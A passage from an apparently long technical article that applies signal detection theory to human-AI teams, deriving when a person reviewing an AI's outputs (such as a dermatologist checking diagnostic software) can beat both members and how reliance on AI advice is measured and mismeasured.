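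team accuracy = both + (human only) × (1 − FAR) + (AI only) × HR

Let o be the share of cases in which only the AI is right, divided by the share in which only the person is right. If o is 2, the AI wins two disagreements for every one that the person wins. The previous section's two conditions for strong synergy, one on switching and one on keeping one's own answer, can then be rewritten as ratios:

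HR / FAR > 1/o (the team beats the person)

(1 − FAR) / (1 − HR) > o (the team beats the AI)

HR/FAR is how much more likely the person is to switch to the AI's answer when it is right than when it is wrong. The other ratio is how much more likely they are to keep their own answer when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

When the AI is the better member, o is above 1, and the team can easily beat the person alone. Even someone who switches to the AI's answer at random has an HR/FAR of 1, which is enough. Beating the AI alone is harder. The AI is right more often than the person when they disagree, so the person has to be selective enough about keeping their own answer to make up for that. When the person is the better member, o is below 1, and beating the person alone is harder than beating the AI.

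With h = 0.70, a = 0.80 and independent errors, only the software is right in 24 of 100 cases and only the dermatologist in 14, so o is 1.71. Suppose the lenient and strict reviewers have their usual rates in these disagreements.

| Reviewer | HR/FAR (must exceed 0.58) | (1 − FAR)/(1 − HR) (must exceed 1.71) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.84/0.50 = 1.68 | 0.50/0.16 = 3.13 | 83.2% |
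| Strict | 0.50/0.16 = 3.13 | 0.84/0.50 = 1.68 | 79.8% |

The lenient reviewer achieves strong synergy, but the strict one, with the same d' of 1, ends up slightly below the software's 80% accuracy.

People in experiments have fallen further short of the threshold for beating the AI. Across the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, the AI disagreed with the person and was right in about 21% of cases and wrong in about 13%, so o was about 1.6. People adopted 34% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice. Their HR/FAR was therefore 1.7, well above the 0.62 they needed to do better than they would alone. But the share of wrong advice they rejected, divided by the share of right advice they rejected, was 0.80/0.66, or 1.2, below the 1.6 they needed to beat the AI. Per 100 cases, switching to the AI's answer gained them about 7 right answers and lost them about 2.6, for a net gain of 4.5,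 compared with 8 if they had always followed the AI.

One can ask how much of that shortfall came from the threshold. The disagreement cases are a small accept/reject problem of their own, with o in place of the odds a/(1 − a), so the best criterion is

c* = −ln(o) / d'

Similarly, when Berger and colleagues plotted accuracy against d' and c, they found that a neutral threshold is best when the two members are equally accurate, and a lower one is best when the AI is more accurate. If we treat their pooled rates as those of a single person, that person has a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, while the best c would be about −1.1. Moving the threshold there would take the team from 3.5 points below the AI to about half a point above it. So nearly all of the deficit comes from reluctance, but the team would need a higher d' to gain a larger lead.

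In this model, some threshold always makes the team more accurate than either member, as long as d' in disagreements is above zero. The medical professionals who read heart tracings had a d' of about 0.85 in disagreements, so a lower threshold could have made them more accurate than the AI. But the gain over the better member can be tiny, and its size depends on how one-sided the disagreements are.

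Two of Berger and colleagues' datasets illustrate this. If errors were independent, o would be about 0.7 for the book reviews, where people were slightly more accurate than the AI, and 6.4 for the hotel reviews, where they did little better than chance. With a d' of 1 and the best threshold, a person would bring the team's accuracy to 90.9% on books, almost 3 points above the better member alone, and 87.2% on hotels, 0.2 points above. The AI is about equally accurate on both, but on hotel reviews it is right in so many of the disagreements that a person with this sensitivity should almost never overrule it.

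A d' of 1 in disagreements is harder to achieve than the d' of 1 over all outputs in the earlier table, because the person's own diagnostic skill no longer contributes to it.

### The ceiling under perfect sensitivity

A person who could always tell who was right would have an HR of 1 and a FAR of 0. If rejecting an output means taking the only other option, they would be right every time. If it means keeping their own answer, they would still be wrong whenever both members were wrong, so

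highest possible accuracy = 1 − P(both wrong)

If the human is right in 70% of cases (h = 0.70), the AI is right in 80% (a = 0.80), and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases, so the team's accuracy can be at most 94%.

People and software often stumble over the same cases, though. A blurred photograph is hard for everyone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

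P(both wrong) = (1 − h)(1 − a) + ρ × √[h(1 − h)·a(1 − a)]

The formulas also give how often the person and the AI disagree. In a yes-or-no task, this is the sum of their error rates minus twice the chance that both are wrong. If the error rates stay the same, each shared error therefore removes two disagreements, one in which the AI would have been right and one in which the person would have been right. The table applies these formulas to the dermatologist and the software, with the best threshold in each case.

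| Error correlation | Both wrong | Disagreements | o | d' = 1 | d' = 2 | Perfect sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 38.0% | 1.7 | 83.2% | 88.3% | 94.0% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 28.8% | 2.1 | 81.7% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.50 | 15.2% | 19.7% | 3.1 | 80.5% | 82.4% | 84.8% |

Correlation lowers the ceiling and also makes it harder to approach, because o rises. The software is still right in 10 more cases per 100 than the dermatologist, but the two disagree less often, so the software is right in a larger share of their disagreements. At a correlation of 0.5, the dermatologist has to keep their own answer 3.1 times as readily when the software is wrong as when it is right, instead of 1.7 times. At a correlation of about 0.76, the dermatologist is wrong whenever the software is wrong, so even with perfect sensitivity the team only matches the software's 80%.

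Perfect sensitivity may also be out of reach because nothing on the screen reveals whether the person or the AI is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a lower and more realistic ceiling, called the rational benchmark. This is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and uses all that information to choose the answer with the higher expected score. If two moles look identical and one of them is malignant, even this decision-maker will make mistakes, and the benchmark includes them. Explanations that the software computes from the same photograph can't raise the benchmark, because a perfectly rational decision-maker would already have extracted any information they contain.

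The framework then splits a real person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. Reliance loss is the accuracy a rational decision-maker would lose if they had to follow the AI in disagreements as often as the real person does. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Suppose the photographs and the two diagnoses contain enough information for a d' of 2 in the cases where the dermatologist and the software disagree, and that errors are independent. The benchmark is then 88.3%. The strict reviewer scores 79.8%, which is 8.5 points lower, and follows the software in 37% of disagreements. A rational decision-maker held to the same 37% would score 83.3%, so reliance loss is 5 points and discrimination loss is the other 3.5.

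The two losses correspond only roughly to criterion and sensitivity, because the share of advice that a person follows depends on both c and d'. Still, separating them avoids a problem with the common definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting outputs when they are correct and rejecting them when they aren't. That definition counts every accepted error as over-reliance. But if an AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer with a d' of 1 and the best possible criterion accepts 81% of its errors, and rejecting more of them would lower accuracy. Guo and colleagues point to studies in which people did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, though researchers using the common definition blamed over-reliance.

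### When the assumptions fail

The ceilings in the tables are based on bell curves of equal width and are quite sensitive to the widths. Suppose the averages are one standard deviation apart, as measured on the correct-output curve, but the incorrect-output curve is twice as wide. Some errors are then obvious, such as when the software labels a tattoo as melanoma. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the best single threshold gives 95.7% accuracy, compared with 95.01% when the widths are equal. The gain over the AI alone is still small, but it is roughly 70 times larger and comes almost entirely from rejecting the few outputs that look absurd.

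If the incorrect-output curve is half as wide instead, errors all look about equally plausible and none is glaring. Even for an AI that is right only 80% of the time, every impression is then more likely to come from a correct output. The best policy is to accept everything, and the ceiling is 80%. So the claim that any d' above zero can beat the AI holds only for curves of equal width. One can also find the ceiling from a measured ROC, without assuming bell curves. The best point is where the ROC's slope equals (1 − a)/a, where a is the AI's accuracy. This is 0.25 for the 80% AI and about 0.05 for the 95% AI. Slopes that shallow usually occur near the top right corner, where the person accepts nearly everything and the outcome depends on the rare outputs that look worst.

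The formulas also assume a fixed threshold. If it drifts from case to case for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as tiredness, the drift acts as extra noise. If the threshold's standard deviation is s times that of the two curves, the effective d' falls to d'/√(1 + s²). With a true d' of 2 and an s of 1, the effective d' is 1.4, and the ceiling for the 80%-accurate AI falls from 88.8% to 84.2%.

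Moving the threshold can also raise accuracy if the reviewer does it for a good reason, such as the software's reported confidence. The software described earlier was right in 57 of its 60 confident cases and 23 of the other 40. A reviewer who ignores the reported confidence and has a d' of 1 can reach 81.4% accuracy with one fixed threshold. If their d' is 1 within each group and they use the best threshold for each, they reach 95.01% on the confident cases and 69.9% on the rest, or 85% overall. Their d' measured over all the cases together would also go up, although they are no better at judging any individual mole.

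The 94% ceiling assumes that people never abandon an answer the AI agrees with, but doing so could raise or lower the team's accuracy. In a yes-or-no task, abandoning a shared answer means taking the other option, which is right if both members were wrong. Someone who abandoned every wrong shared answer and kept every right one could exceed the ceiling and reach 100%. But with independent errors, the dermatologist and the software are right together in 56 of 100 cases and wrong together in 6. Abandoning shared answers therefore raises accuracy only if the dermatologist abandons wrong ones at more than 9 times the rate of right ones.

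With more than two options, the dermatologist and the software can disagree and both be wrong. Accepting the software's answer then doesn't lower the team's accuracy, because the dermatologist's own answer was wrong too. The false-alarm rate (FAR) in the formula should therefore cover only the disagreements in which the person was right.

The largest change comes in open-ended tasks, such as writing a summary or a piece of code, where rejecting the output leaves the person with nothing until they produce a replacement. Let s₁ be the chance that the replacement is right when the rejected output was correct, and s₀ the chance that it is right when the rejected output was wrong. Then

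team accuracy = a × [HR + (1 − HR)·s₁] + (1 − a) × (1 − FAR)·s₀

In the two-option task, where rejecting an error fixes it, s₁ is 0 and s₀ is 1. In open-ended work, s₀ may be low, because the problems the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If s₁ is 0.7 and s₀ is 0.3, a reviewer with a d' of 2 working with an AI that is 80% accurate can reach 82.6% accuracy, compared with 88.8% in the two-option task. Perfect sensitivity would give 86%, since the reviewer would notice every error but could fix only 30% of them.

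## Where does the ability to spot an AI's error come from?

A dermatologist can catch some of a diagnostic AI's errors by looking at the mole, even without knowing how the AI works. The AI may supply further evidence, such as a low confidence score. People can also test some outputs directly, as when a programmer runs AI-written code.

### The person's own evidence

With only two possible diagnoses, any evidence about the mole is also evidence about the software's label.

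Let x be the strength of the dermatologist's impression that the mole is malignant. If the dermatologist's first-order d' is 1, x averages +0.5 for malignant moles and −0.5 for harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the software's errors are independent of the dermatologist's, these figures don't depend on the software's label. Among moles labeled malignant, x therefore averages +0.5 when the label is correct and −0.5 when it is incorrect. Among moles labeled harmless, the same is true of −x. In both cases, the dermatologist's impression separates correct labels from incorrect ones with a d' of 1, so their second-order sensitivity can equal their first-order sensitivity.

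Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) describes how to use this evidence. The dermatologist has two thresholds for calling a mole malignant, a low one for moles that the software labels malignant and a high one for moles that it labels harmless. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives the best thresholds. If a share p of the moles with a given label are malignant, the dermatologist should call one of them malignant when its appearance is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely for a malignant mole as for a harmless one.

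For example, suppose half of all moles are malignant, and the software has a d' of 2 and favours neither label. The software is right 84.1% of the time, and the dermatologist alone is right 69.1% of the time. The best thresholds are x = −1.67 after "malignant" and x = +1.67 after "harmless", so the dermatologist should overrule the software only when the mole looks very unlike its label. In 10,000 cases, the dermatologist would catch 193 of the software's 1,587 errors and wrongly overrule 127 correct labels, raising accuracy to 84.8%. The accept/reject formula in the previous section gives the same result for an AI that is right 84.1% of the time and a checker with a d' of 1.

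The dermatologist could do better if the software also showed how strong its evidence was. If the noise in the two sets of evidence is independent, combining them optimally gives a d' of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24, and the right answer 86.8% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other AIs.

| AI's d' | AI alone | Best use of its labels | Pooled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 70.5% | 71.2% |
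| 1 | 69.1% | 74.2% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 84.8% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 93.32% | 93.35% | 94.3% |

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, computed the best aided d' for many such pairs and fitted a formula to the results:

best aided d' ≈ √(d'_human² + d'_AI² − 0.3 × d'_human × d'_AI)

The last term is roughly what the pair loses because the AI answers only yes or no. For the dermatologist and the software, the formula gives 2.10, slightly above the exact value of 2.06. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that pairing helps most when the two members are about equally sensitive, and very little when one is much more sensitive than the other.

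Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) argue in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* that, without strong reasons to think otherwise, we should assume that people can't tell an aid's good advice from its bad advice. They reason that assuming people can do this amounts to claiming that the less accurate problem solver outperforms the more accurate one before even working on the problem. This is right about someone who hasn't looked at the mole, but a dermatologist who has looked can catch some of the software's errors without being more accurate overall. She only needs evidence that the software lacks. In practice, though, their assumption is nearly right when the software is much more accurate than the dermatologist. With a d' of 1, she can correct a net 3 cases in 10,000 for software with a d' of 3.

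### Moving the threshold too little

In experiments, people shift their thresholds toward the model's optimum, but not far enough. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, asked people to judge whether images contained more blue or orange dots. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. Across three experiments of about 40 people each, participants were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have scored 93% by copying it. By our calculation, someone with their average unaided accuracy could have reached about 95% with the aid.

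In the first experiment, the gap between participants' two thresholds was about 1.3 standard deviations, half the model's optimal gap. Bartlett and McCarley warn that this doesn't prove people think the way the model describes, because someone who judged the images without the aid and sometimes copied its answer would also seem to have two thresholds. The model is therefore better supported as a standard of good performance than as a description of how people think.

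The best gap between the thresholds is 2 × ln(a/(1 − a))/d', where a is the AI's accuracy and d' is the person's sensitivity. It widens as the AI gets more accurate and as the task gets harder for the person. People fall furthest short of the best gap under these same conditions, according to *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants.

### Shared errors and unfamiliar problems

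All these calculations assume that whatever misleads the software doesn't also mislead the dermatologist, but both judgments are based on the same photograph. If the noise in their evidence has a correlation of 0.5, the dermatologist still has a d' of 1 for moles and is right 69% of the time. But the dermatologist's d' for telling the software's correct labels from its incorrect ones falls from 1 to about 0.4.

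In this example, even that remaining ability can't improve the team's accuracy, because the dermatologist's evidence is now a noisier version of the software's. A "malignant" label is still more likely to be right than wrong, no matter how harmless the mole looks to the dermatologist, so the best policy is to accept every label. This happens even though the correlation between the two members' errors is only about 0.3. The damage is smaller when the two are closer in ability, because the dermatologist then still has some evidence that the software lacks.

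*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured the correlation between human and model errors on questions about topics such as bias and deception by AI systems. Groups of three people and an AI model had similar accuracy (62.5% and 65.3%), and their errors had a correlation of 0.41. The errors of two different models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. People's errors therefore overlapped less with a model's than another model's did, which is an argument for having a person, rather than a second model, check a model's answers. Someone who could always pick the better of the human and model answers would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 75% when picking between the two models' answers.

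*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting, where the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, quite strongly in one dataset and more modestly in another. Prompting the model to reason like a contrarian, correct for likely human errors or rely on different information did not reliably remove the correlation.

People can also make worse decisions when they treat evidence they share with an AI as if it were independent. For example, a doctor who is worried by a test result may become even more worried when an AI agrees, without realising that the AI relied on the same result. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect. In their mathematical model, the effect depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When this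 share is low, people benefit from the AI even if they neglect the overlap. When it is intermediate, a sufficiently strong AI helps, but a weak one makes people less accurate than they would be alone. When it is high, the best option is always the person alone or the AI alone, rather than a person assisted by the AI.

Sometimes the person has hardly any evidence of their own. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) selected questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, was least confident. People recruited online answered 28.4% of them correctly without help. When they saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, they got 38.3% right, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points, which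 was not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. The improvement therefore came mostly from adopting correct answers and very little from catching errors.

### Judging one's own answer

The dermatologist in the worked example looks at the mole but waits for the software's label before making a diagnosis. Suppose they decide first, calling a mole malignant whenever x is above zero. If they say "harmless" and the software says "malignant", x must be below zero, and the only evidence left is how far below. When the two disagree, a dermatologist using the best thresholds would adopt 95% of the software's correct labels and 82% of its incorrect ones, which gives a d' of about 0.7 for those cases. The final accuracy is still 84.8%.

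This works only if the dermatologist remembers how close the decision was. If they remember only the diagnosis, they can't tell a disagreement in which they were nearly certain from one in which they were almost guessing. Their d' in disagreements is then zero, and the best they can do is copy the software and score 84.1%. Someone who reinterprets the photograph to defend their first answer could score lower.

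When there are only two options and the person and the software disagree, exactly one of them is right, so judging whether the software is right is the same as judging whether one's own answer is wrong. This is a type 2 task, restricted to the cases in which the software disagrees. Spotting the software's errors in these cases depends on the person's metacognition, or ability to judge their own judgements.

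Lehner and colleagues give an example in which this ability alone lets the team outperform both of its members. A user is right 60% of the time and an aid is right 70% of the time, independently of each other. The user can predict with 70% accuracy whether they will succeed on a problem. If they solve the problems on which they expect to succeed and follow the aid on the others, they will be right 74% of the time without having to inspect the aid's answers. The example generously assumes that making the prediction takes no time.

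Image classification provides similar evidence. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers) combined labels and confidence ratings that 145 people had already given to distorted photographs with those from 20 versions of image-recognition software. For each photograph, a statistical rule chose either the person or the software, depending on which was more likely to be right given their stated confidence. Pairs could be more accurate when the person's confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. However, the people never saw the software's answers, so the result shows how useful their confidence could be but not whether they would use it well themselves.

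When there are more than two options, doubting one's own answer is weaker evidence that the AI's answer is right. A doctor who suspects that their own diagnosis of eczema is wrong can't conclude from that doubt alone that the AI's diagnosis of melanoma is right.

### The AI's confidence

In the worked example, the team was 2 percentage points more accurate when the software showed how strong its evidence was than when it gave only labels. A confidence score is one way to show this.

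*Beyond Accuracy*, also by Li and Steyvers, models how the team's accuracy depends on the AI's metacognitive sensitivity, or how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The AI's confidence scores follow two bell curves (on a transformed scale), one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. Let m be the distance between the curves in standard deviations, a the AI's accuracy, and h the person's accuracy, which is the same on every case. The person knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and follows it whenever that exceeds h. This gives

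team accuracy = a × [1 − Φ(r)] + h × [a × Φ(r) + (1 − a) × Φ(r + m)]

r = [ln(h/(1 − h)) − ln(a/(1 − a))]/m − m/2

The first term covers cases where the person follows the AI and the AI is right. The second covers cases where the AI isn't confident enough and the person relies on their own answer, which is right.

Li and Steyvers also express metacognitive sensitivity as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. At an AUC of 0.5, confidence is uninformative, and at 1 it separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly. If a person is right 70% of the time, the formula gives a team accuracy of 80.6% with an AI that is right 80% of the time and has an AUC of 0.64. With a less accurate AI that is right 75% of the time but has an AUC of 0.92, team accuracy would be 86.2%.

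Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched moving dots in four colours and chose the most common colour. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials and learned the right answer after each one. We calculated the last column of the table from the formula.

| AI accuracy | AUC | People alone | People with AI | Formula |
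|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than the three AIs that were more accurate but had less informative confidence. People came fairly close to the formula's predictions. The predictions aren't a strict upper limit, because the formula doesn't account for people being surer of some answers than others.

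The less accurate AI has no such advantage when the person has almost no chance of answering correctly, because knowing that the AI is probably wrong doesn't help someone who has no better answer. The exception is a two-option task, where they could choose the other option. The trade-off may also be uncommon in practice. Among 102 versions of open-source language models that Li and Steyvers examined on a reading test, accuracy and AUC correlated at 0.84, so the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too.

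Metacognitive sensitivity is different from calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An AI that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its scores to tell which answers are wrong. An AI that reports 99% confidence whenever it is right and 98% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but anyone who knows the pattern can identify every error. Developers can often repair calibration after training by converting each score into a more realistic one, which leaves the AUC unchanged if the scores stay in the same order.

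Xu and colleagues ran into this limit. They recalibrated GPT-5-mini's confidence on 1,586 questions, then used it with people's confidence in a rule for choosing between the model's answer and the majority answer of human raters. Accuracy on the test questions rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, even though the raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions. The model's confidence was distributed similarly over its right and wrong answers, so the rule couldn't be used to identify the questions on which to prefer the raters.

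People may also fail to use scores that are informative. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, the aid gave a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". By our calculation, these numbers had an AUC of about 0.90, nearly the same as in the third row of the table. Yet participants who saw them improved no more than those who saw only "orange" or "blue". One possible reason is that the scale was hard to interpret. A strength of 2.14 meant that the aid was 99.8% likely to be right, and 0.3 meant 71%, but participants were told only that higher was better. The aid also made so few errors that participants had little chance to learn what a low number meant.

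### Checks that need no rival answer

People can sometimes check an output without having an answer of their own. Few people can find the two prime factors of 8,051 in their heads, but anyone told they are 83 and 97 can confirm this by multiplying on paper. On this problem, their second-order ability is nearly perfect even though they have almost no first-order ability. Lehner and colleagues' pessimism about less accurate problem solvers doesn't apply here, because checking the answer is a different and easier problem than finding it.

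Verifying an answer is easier than producing it when the output includes something a person can test, such as a factorisation, a program they can run, or a claim with a page reference. A bare label of "malignant" gives a dermatologist nothing to test, so checking it means examining the mole again or ordering a biopsy, either of which would have been just as informative without the software.

Many checks can expose an error but can't establish that an output is correct. Suppose an AI writes 100 programs, of which 80 are correct, and a tester runs each on a few inputs with known results. All 80 correct programs pass, as do 8 of the 20 faulty ones, so the tester catches 12 faulty programs without rejecting any correct ones. Someone who reads the code with a d' of 2 and the best threshold would also catch about 12, but would reject 3 or 4 correct programs. The d' formula doesn't suit the tester,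 because accepting every correct program gives a hit rate of 1, which makes d' infinite even though 8 faulty programs passed.

A check may also test something slightly different from correctness. Following a citation shows whether the source exists and supports the claim. If the source doesn't exist, the reference is wrong, but the claim may still be true. Even if the source supports the claim, the source and the claim may both be wrong.

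Independence matters here as much as it did for the dermatologist. If an AI misreads a request and then writes both the program and its tests, the same misreading can affect both, and the faulty program will pass. Omissions are also hard to spot. A reader can check each sentence of a summary against the original document, but finding what the summary left out requires reading the whole document, which is most of the work of writing a summary.

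Splitting a problem into parts can make some of it easier to check. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break questions into subtasks and propose an answer to each. People then answered the subtasks on which the model was unsure, and the model assembled a final answer. On the questions selected for low confidence, this raised human accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 10 points for factual questions that required searching. Both gains come from small samples, just 30 of the 300 questions in each set. Accuracy didn't improve on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about, not whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

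## How is this ability measured, and what distorts the measurement?

A common measure of reliance on AI is the percentage of correct advice that people follow and the percentage of incorrect advice that they ignore. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, points out that this measure doesn't distinguish between accepting advice and reaching the same answer independently. For example, a dermatologist who sees a mole together with the software's label, "malignant", and diagnoses it as malignant may have accepted the label or made the same diagnosis on her own. Experimenters can get around this problem by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's output, or by comparing people who see the output with others who don't.

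### Asking for an answer first

In the first design, people answer, see the AI's output and may then revise their answer. The experimenter counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out that the other cases don't clearly show reliance. The hit rate (HR) is how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is how often they switched when it was wrong. Six of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed allow this direct count.

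Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's can change how they use it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest in which some people answered first and others saw the AI's prediction immediately. Those who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. A d' measured with one design may therefore not apply to the other.

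People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI. In the colonoscopy study that supplied two of Berger and colleagues' datasets, doctors diagnosed each lesion without advice and then again, at least two weeks later, with advice. Suppose a doctor is always right about 50 of 100 lesions, always wrong about 10 and guessing on the other 40. She diagnoses them all twice and ignores the AI's advice. On average, 30 of her first answers are wrong, and 10 of those become right the second time. The other 70 are right, and 10 of those become wrong. If the AI's errors are unrelated to hers, the experimenter will record an HR of 33% and a FAR of 14%, which gives a d' of 0.64 even though she ignored the advice. A control group that answers twice without advice would show how often people switch without the AI's influence.

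### Inferring acceptance from a control group

In the second design, people see the case and the AI's output together. They give no answer before seeing the output, so the experimenter has to estimate what they would have said without the AI.

Berger and colleagues calculated an acceptance rate for each beer, book and hotel review and each news headline. They treated the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI as the potential for change, then divided the drop in disagreement among people who saw the AI's output by that share. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI about a review and only 30% of those who saw the AI's output did, the acceptance rate is 10/40, or 25%. HR is the average of these rates over the AI's correct outputs, and FAR is the average over its incorrect outputs.

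Sometimes the advised group disagrees with the AI more than the control group does, which makes the rate negative. Berger and colleagues set such rates to zero, reasoning that moving away from the advice means rejecting it. But negative rates also arise by chance, especially in small groups. Chance makes other rates too high, so raising only the negative ones to zero pushes the average up.

The hotel reviews are most vulnerable to this problem, because only about five people judged each review in each condition. Suppose half of people disagree with the AI when they don't see its answer. By our calculation, if nobody followed the advice, the procedure would still give an average acceptance rate of 19%. If people really accepted 50% of correct advice and 10% of incorrect advice, the procedure would give about 49% and 24%, so the true d' of 1.28 would be estimated as 0.69. The bias is smaller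 for the beer and book reviews, which more than 90 people judged in each condition.

Berger and colleagues also recorded an acceptance rate of zero whenever the whole control group agreed with the AI. There was nobody to persuade, so the rate is undefined, and counting it as zero lowers the average. If this happens mostly when the AI is right, it lowers HR more than FAR. Adding up the actual changes across all cases, including negative ones, and dividing by the total possible change would largely avoid both problems.

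### Relative reliance

Many studies now use two scores that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 instead of d'. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of final answers that were right when the person's first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the same share for cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

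When a task has two options and the person and the AI disagree, relative AI reliance (RAIR) equals the hit rate (HR), and relative self-reliance (RSR) equals 1 − the false-alarm rate (FAR). With more options, RSR also falls when someone switches from a correct answer to one the AI didn't suggest.

The scores need a first answer for every case, but they don't assume bell curves. Either score is misleading on its own, as these hypothetical reviewers show.

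| Reviewer | RAIR | RSR | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 |
| Strict | 0.50 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| Accepts 90% at random | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The reviewer who accepts at random has the highest RAIR. For anyone who can't tell right from wrong advice, RAIR and RSR add up to 1, so a gain in RAIR shows better discrimination only if RSR doesn't fall by as much. The sum doesn't measure sensitivity alone, since it is 1.38 for the neutral reviewer and 1.34 for two others, although all three have the same d'.

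Studies also label the same behaviour differently. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three frameworks. Suppose the person and the AI are both wrong at first, but the person ends up with the right answer. One framework classifies this as appropriate reliance, another classifies it as beneficial under-reliance, and the third, by Schemmer and colleagues, leaves it out of its scores.

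### Ratings and meta-d'

People can rate how likely each output is to be right, say from 1 to 6, instead of accepting or rejecting it. The experimenter can then treat each step on the scale as a possible threshold and plot several points of the ROC. The area under it is the AUC used earlier for the AI's confidence, now calculated from the person's ratings, with ties counting as half. In the equal-variance model, a d' of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76. The AUC doesn't require assuming bell curves, but it measures only how well the ratings separate right outputs from wrong ones, so someone with a high AUC may still accept nearly everything.

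When people rate their confidence in their own answers, the same area is called the type 2 AUC. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that this measure depends on first-order ability, because the evidence behind an answer also limits how well anyone can judge that answer. By our calculation, an unbiased observer who makes perfect use of their evidence has a type 2 AUC of 0.66 if their first-order d' is 1, and 0.80 if it is 2. Someone comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that the second observer has more insight into their own mistakes.

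Psychologists developed meta-d' to deal with this. It is the first-order d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the person's actual d' gives a ratio, which is 1 when the ratings reflect all the available evidence. A dermatologist with a first-order d' of 2 and a type 2 AUC of 0.66 has a meta-d' of about 1 and a ratio of about 0.5, so her confidence ratings reflect only part of what she saw.

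Measuring meta-d' requires a two-option task, confidence ratings and the assumptions of signal detection theory. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio meta-d'/d' is independent of first-order ability and of general over- or underconfidence. The ratio can also exceed 1 if people gather more evidence between answering and rating their confidence.

Their experiments concern language models rating their own answers. For a person checking an AI, meta-d' is most useful if the experimenter collects confidence ratings before showing the AI's output. The experimenter can then tell whether someone who rarely knows when to defer to the AI had poor evidence about the case or used that evidence poorly. Once the person has seen the AI's answer, the ratings draw on evidence that the person's first-order d' doesn't cover.

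### When there are few errors

An accurate AI makes very few errors, so an experimenter has little data for estimating FAR. Suppose a test contains 100 correct outputs and 5 incorrect ones, and a reviewer accepts 90 of the correct ones.

| Incorrect outputs accepted | FAR | d' |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 1.53 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 2.12 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | infinite |

A single decision can move d' by half a point or more. If a reviewer accepts no errors, d' is infinite, because z(0) has no finite value. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts in the table of outcomes. For the reviewer who accepts none of the 5 errors, this gives a FAR of 0.5/6 and a d' of about 2.6. If the test had contained 50 errors and the reviewer had accepted none, d' would be about 3.6. So when d' differs between a test with common errors and one with rare errors, part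 of the difference can come from the correction.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate each person's d' and c, along with how these vary across the group. Someone with few informative trials gets an estimate closer to the group average, and each estimate comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Each of the 131 participants judged 216 images with advice from a simulated AI that was designed to be wrong on about 43 of them.

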